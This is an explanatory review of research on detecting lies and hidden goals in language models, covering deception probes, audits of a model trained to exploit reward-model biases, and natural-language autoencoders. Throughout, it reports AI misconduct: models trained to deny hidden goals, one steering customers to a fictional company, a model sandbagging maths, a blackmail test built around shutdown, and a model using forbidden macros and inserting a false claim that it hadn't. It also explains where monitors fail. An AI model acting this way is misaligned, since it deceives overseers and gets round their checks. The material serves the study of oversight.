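Most of these studies define a lie as a statement the model believes is false. To label a reply as a lie, researchers therefore need to know what the model believes, which is what they want to learn from the detector.

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark, infers a model's beliefs from what the model says in other circumstances. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes several of the benchmark's tests. In one, the model answers a question wrongly when told to deceive, although it otherwise answers correctly. In others, it denies knowing the answer when the user states a harmful purpose, or contradicts its established description of itself. According to Cooney and colleagues, existing detectors did little better than chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

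Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that labels like these can be wrong because a prompt can change what a model believes. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They conclude that Gemini had probably updated its belief about itself and wasn't lying. But when Gemini played a secret agent assuring the president that a facility was secure, it almost always dropped the role when told to. It had also included stage directions in its answer, as if it were writing fiction.

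A deliberately false answer may not be an attempt to deceive. In an early version of one Liars' Bench test, the user claimed that a correct answer would help to build a weapon and demanded a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose.

Smith and colleagues are most interested in strategic deception, in which a system acts because of how this will affect someone else's beliefs, as a poker player does when bluffing. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may only have learned a reflex. To distinguish strategic deception from a reflex, researchers would have to change what the model takes its audience to believe and check whether its behaviour also changes.

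Developers could train detectors to find statements the model believes are false, instead of strategic deception. They would no longer need to establish the model's intent, but they would still need to establish what it believes. Written reasoning can be evidence of what the model believes, but labels based on it miss any deception the model doesn't write about. Cooney and colleagues describe a more general circularity. Showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so a test set can contain only lies that someone could already detect.

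### Lies that the transcript doesn't reveal

Cooney and colleagues tried to get better labels by training 13 models to have hidden beliefs or behaviours that appear in their reasoning but that they deny when asked. One model believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went" into French, it chose the feminine form, which suggests that the belief affects more than its answers to direct questions about gender.

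The detectors had worked fairly well on models told to lie. On the trained models, the Goldowsky-Dill probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on replies to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Part of the problem was the threshold, since both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. Another model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies visible in that reasoning.

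Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got stronger results in *Telling FIBS*. They used larger probes that combine information from several layers and many tokens, and trained them on about 153,000 conversations. Nearly all the falsehoods in these conversations contradict either something stated earlier or a well-known fact. They then tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues.

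The most revealing comparison used two models that both denied having a particular goal, which only one of them had. With their reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but the best probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. A topic or tone shared by both sets of denials can't explain this. The probe may have responded to some trace of having been trained to deny that goal, although the probe's own training data contained nothing of the kind.

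The AUROC was above 0.9 for five of the eight models and between 0.81 and 0.83 for two. For the eighth, which was trained to underperform at maths, it was 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. As in the earlier study, the researchers kept only lies that a monitor could find in the model's reasoning.

In these tests, an investigator asks about a particular goal, the model denies having it, and the probe indicates whether the model treats that denial as false. The probe doesn't recover the hidden goal, because the investigator's question already names it. Before reading the probe's score, the researchers also added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" The model's preference for "Yes" or "No" was about as informative as the probe's score, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe.

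A probe's result can also depend on who the model is talking to. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of the false denials made to business customers, but only 2% of those made to free users, with whom the model behaved normally. They suggest that the character the model adopts with free users may "believe" that it has no hidden goal. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user could conclude that it was honest.

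A model can also be hostile without lying. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two models with equally hostile behaviour, one that conceals its hostility and one that has a rationale for it. A probe detected the first model 100% of the time and the second 0% of the time. A safety monitor should flag the second model too, even though a lie detector arguably shouldn't.

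### Auditing a model with a hidden goal

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues built a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku as a test case for finding hidden goals. The variant tries to please reward models, which score an AI's answers during training. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, it first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of the biases and hide why. Auditors see a collection of odd habits and have to find what connects them.

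| Tool | What it revealed |
|---|---|
| SAE trained on general text | Features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes |
| Jacobian lens | The words "reward" and "bias" |
| NLA | Descriptions of the habits as "known reward model biases", sometimes naming the Oxford study |

The auditors in the NLA experiments were AI agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with NLAs succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while those with other interpretability tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. In earlier work, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same documents as the model, but failed when the SAE was trained without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the SAEs in that work may have helped mainly by letting agents search for incriminating training data.

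An investigator using the SAE or the Jacobian lens has to infer the model's goal. The terms "reward" and "bias" would fit a model that exploits biased reward models, one that tries to avoid exploiting them, or one that is thinking about research on them. NLA descriptions leave less to infer because they link a particular habit to a known cause. In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions of this behavior as a reward-model bias.

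Even so, the agent read something closer to a belief than a goal. An audit succeeded if it established that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon, even if it didn't show that the model wanted high scores. The agent could infer that goal from the model's knowledge and behaviour together, as people usually do when working out what someone wants.

Some of the knowledge may also have come from the NLA. Its verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained information from the Oxford documents even though its own training data didn't. It might have recognised chocolate in a recipe and supplied the explanation itself. Running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would test this. If its descriptions still mentioned reward-model biases, they would be poor evidence of what the audited model represents.

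### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Developers want to know whether a model suspects it is being tested, because it might behave differently outside the test. In one Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4.6 discovers that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In a run where it declined to blackmail him and voiced no suspicion of a test, an NLA description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

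Anthropic reports signs of such awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was under 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The steering and the more realistic prompts described earlier mostly changed the readings as expected, which helps corroborate them.

The percentages are unreliable as absolute rates, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them only for comparisons. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the whole transcript as aware if any description referred to a test. If one description in 1,000 did so by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. Sampling can also miss real cases, and in the blackmail test the model voiced suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The researchers' examples of awareness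 also include "Consistent with swebench task format", which might show only that the model recognises a kind of problem, not that it believes someone is testing it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that in safety tests where the Jacobian lens returned "fake" and "fictional", removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model hadn't otherwise shown. This is stronger evidence than the words alone, because it shows that the representations affect the model's behaviour. But "fictional" also appears when a model plays a character, so removing it might both hide the signs of a test and blur the distinction between the character and the Assistant.

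Anthropic has used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview system card, the safety report published with the model, describes a task that forbade macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it hadn't. NLA descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, though the model never wrote that it intended this. NLAs require too much compute for large-scale monitoring because they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation.

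### Is a bag of concepts enough?

The argument for monitoring concepts is that a reviewer can work out the rest. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope" for lie detectors, that they will be one useful tool among several, from a "strong hope" that they will justify confident claims about a model's beliefs. A moderately accurate signal is enough for the weak hope, even if it detects misbehaviour in general rather than lying specifically. If the concepts "secretly" and "trick" appear while a model writes code, as they did in a model trained to write malicious code, a reviewer can inspect the code.

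Researchers can sometimes diagnose a fault from a single concept, without recovering a complete proposition. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. References to Russian kept appearing in NLA descriptions long before the answer began, so researchers suspected faulty training data. They found examples in which only the question had been translated into English.

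One argument against these monitors is that harmless and harmful states often involve the same concepts. Dawlah and colleagues point out that deception is involved both when a model plans to deceive its user and when a user plans to deceive the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a less obvious example, in which they rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, and NLA descriptions at that answer referred to deception, which could look like a plan to mislead the user. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone, because the references appeared only at the answer and a separate analysis of the model's computation showed that it had worked out 491 before using the tool.

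In that case, reviewers could resolve the ambiguity by checking the sum and tracing the computation. They can also recognize a flagged response as a translation or a scene from a play by reading it, provided there aren't too many false alarms to read. Review helps much less when two models give the same denial and only one is lying. The transcripts don't show which one, and a list containing "goal", "hidden" and "deny" could fit either model. A monitor for such cases has to detect whether the model treats its own statement as false.
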